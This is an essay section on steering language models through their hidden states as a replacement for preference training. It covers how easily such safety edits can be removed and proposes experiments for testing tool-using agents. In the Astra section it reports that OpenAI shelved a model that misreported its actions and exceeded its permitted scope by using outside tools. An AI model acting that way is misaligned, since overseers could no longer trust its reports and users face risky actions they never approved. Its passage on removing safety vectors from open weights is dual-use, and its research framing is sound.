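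Most methods that aim to replace preference training lack this independence, because they learn from preference pairs or from a reward model. PaLRS and DSPA do not change the weights, so the model cannot learn to please the people who labelled the data. But their edits to the hidden states can still pick up superficial features of the labels, such as the conversational style that DSPA mostly targets.

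Critics of RLHF also worry that it hides problems, so that developers never look for deeper solutions. Christiano doubts this and notes that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF. A removable edit makes such study easier because researchers can switch it off and examine the underlying fault in the same model.

### Whoever runs the model can remove the edit

Being able to switch off an edit is useful to a responsible operator, but anyone else who controls the computer can switch it off too. If a developer publishes a model's weights and relies on a separate steering vector for safety, a user can run the weights without the vector, so the developer has in effect published an unaligned model. RE-Control and DSPA have the same weakness, because all of their safety effect comes from software outside the language model.

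An adapter or a fixed vector is harder to remove once it is merged into the weights, but steering or further fine-tuning can still weaken the model's refusals. Preference training is also harder to undo than a separate vector, though someone with access to the weights and some technical skill can undo much of it.

On a company's own servers, accidental removal may be the greater danger. If the inference software fails to load the vector after an update, the model will still answer fluently, and users may not notice. Two design principles that Hendrycks and Mazeika take from other industries would help. A fail-safe could stop the server from answering when the vector is missing, and separation of duties would prevent any single employee from changing or removing it.

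Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommend building in safety early. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense estimating that about 75% of safety-critical decisions are made early in a system's development, and they warn that later additions cost more and are sometimes impossible. Hidden-state edits are late additions by design. They are inexpensive, so the objection about cost applies less to them, but they may not be able to fix every fault that earlier training left in a model.

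### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Most tests of hidden-state methods use short answers from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, but some of the most pressing concerns in 2026 are about much more capable models that carry out long tasks with software tools. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to do.

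According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*, the model also improved on its predecessor by writing better, handling complex jobs on its own and stopping less often before a task was finished, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness". But it would also carry on without checking with the user, sometimes using outside tools and services when that was risky. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. In Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, Jain says it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it overcome obstacles.

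This delay is the third of Leike's kinds of alignment tax. OpenAI loses the October release, and its users go without the improvements. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will look for the root cause of the problems, apply reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour, and then use the underlying model for later versions of GPT-6. None of the news reports gives a timeline for this work or figures from the tests.

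A replacement for DPO that used less compute would not have avoided the delay, because OpenAI stopped the release over the finished model's bad behaviour. A hidden-state method could shorten the delay only if it corrected that behaviour. Its practical advantage here is that engineers can make and try a vector quickly. They would still need to repeat the safety tests, which may take longer than making the edit.

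None of the papers on RAHF, BiPO, RE-Control, DSPA and Zhang and colleagues' CAST controller gives a model real tools and checks whether it exceeds its authority or misreports what it has done. The steering audits by Siu's, Xiong's and Li's teams don't do this either. Zou and colleagues come closest by using MACHIAVELLI, where the model takes a long series of actions, but only in text-based games. Studies of truthfulness are also only loosely related, because a model can correctly identify common misconceptions as false and still falsely report that it ran a program.

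The existing results may not hold for agents. A fixed vector steers the model the same way whether or not the user has given permission, so one that discourages the use of outside tools might stop the model from using tools it is allowed to use. That would bring back the laziness OpenAI had reduced. RE-Control and DSPA adapt to the context, but their experiments used short conversations, and an agent's authority may depend on an instruction from hundreds of steps earlier. Greater capability may also make the problem harder. In Ren and colleagues' data, which cover chat models from 2024 and earlier, more capable models were more sycophantic and did worse on MACHIAVELLI.

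To test this, researchers could build a steering vector from pairs of task records, where an agent asked for permission or reported its actions accurately in one record and didn't in the other. They could then run the agent on new tasks at several steering strengths and count unauthorised actions, false reports and completed tasks. If unauthorised actions and false reports fell at much lower steering strengths than completed tasks did, steering would offer a better trade-off than the one Jain describes. Researchers could also compare the steered agent with one trained on the same records using DPO or reinforcement learning. Only OpenAI can run this experiment on Astra, because it requires access to the hidden states, but other researchers could run it on agents with published weights.
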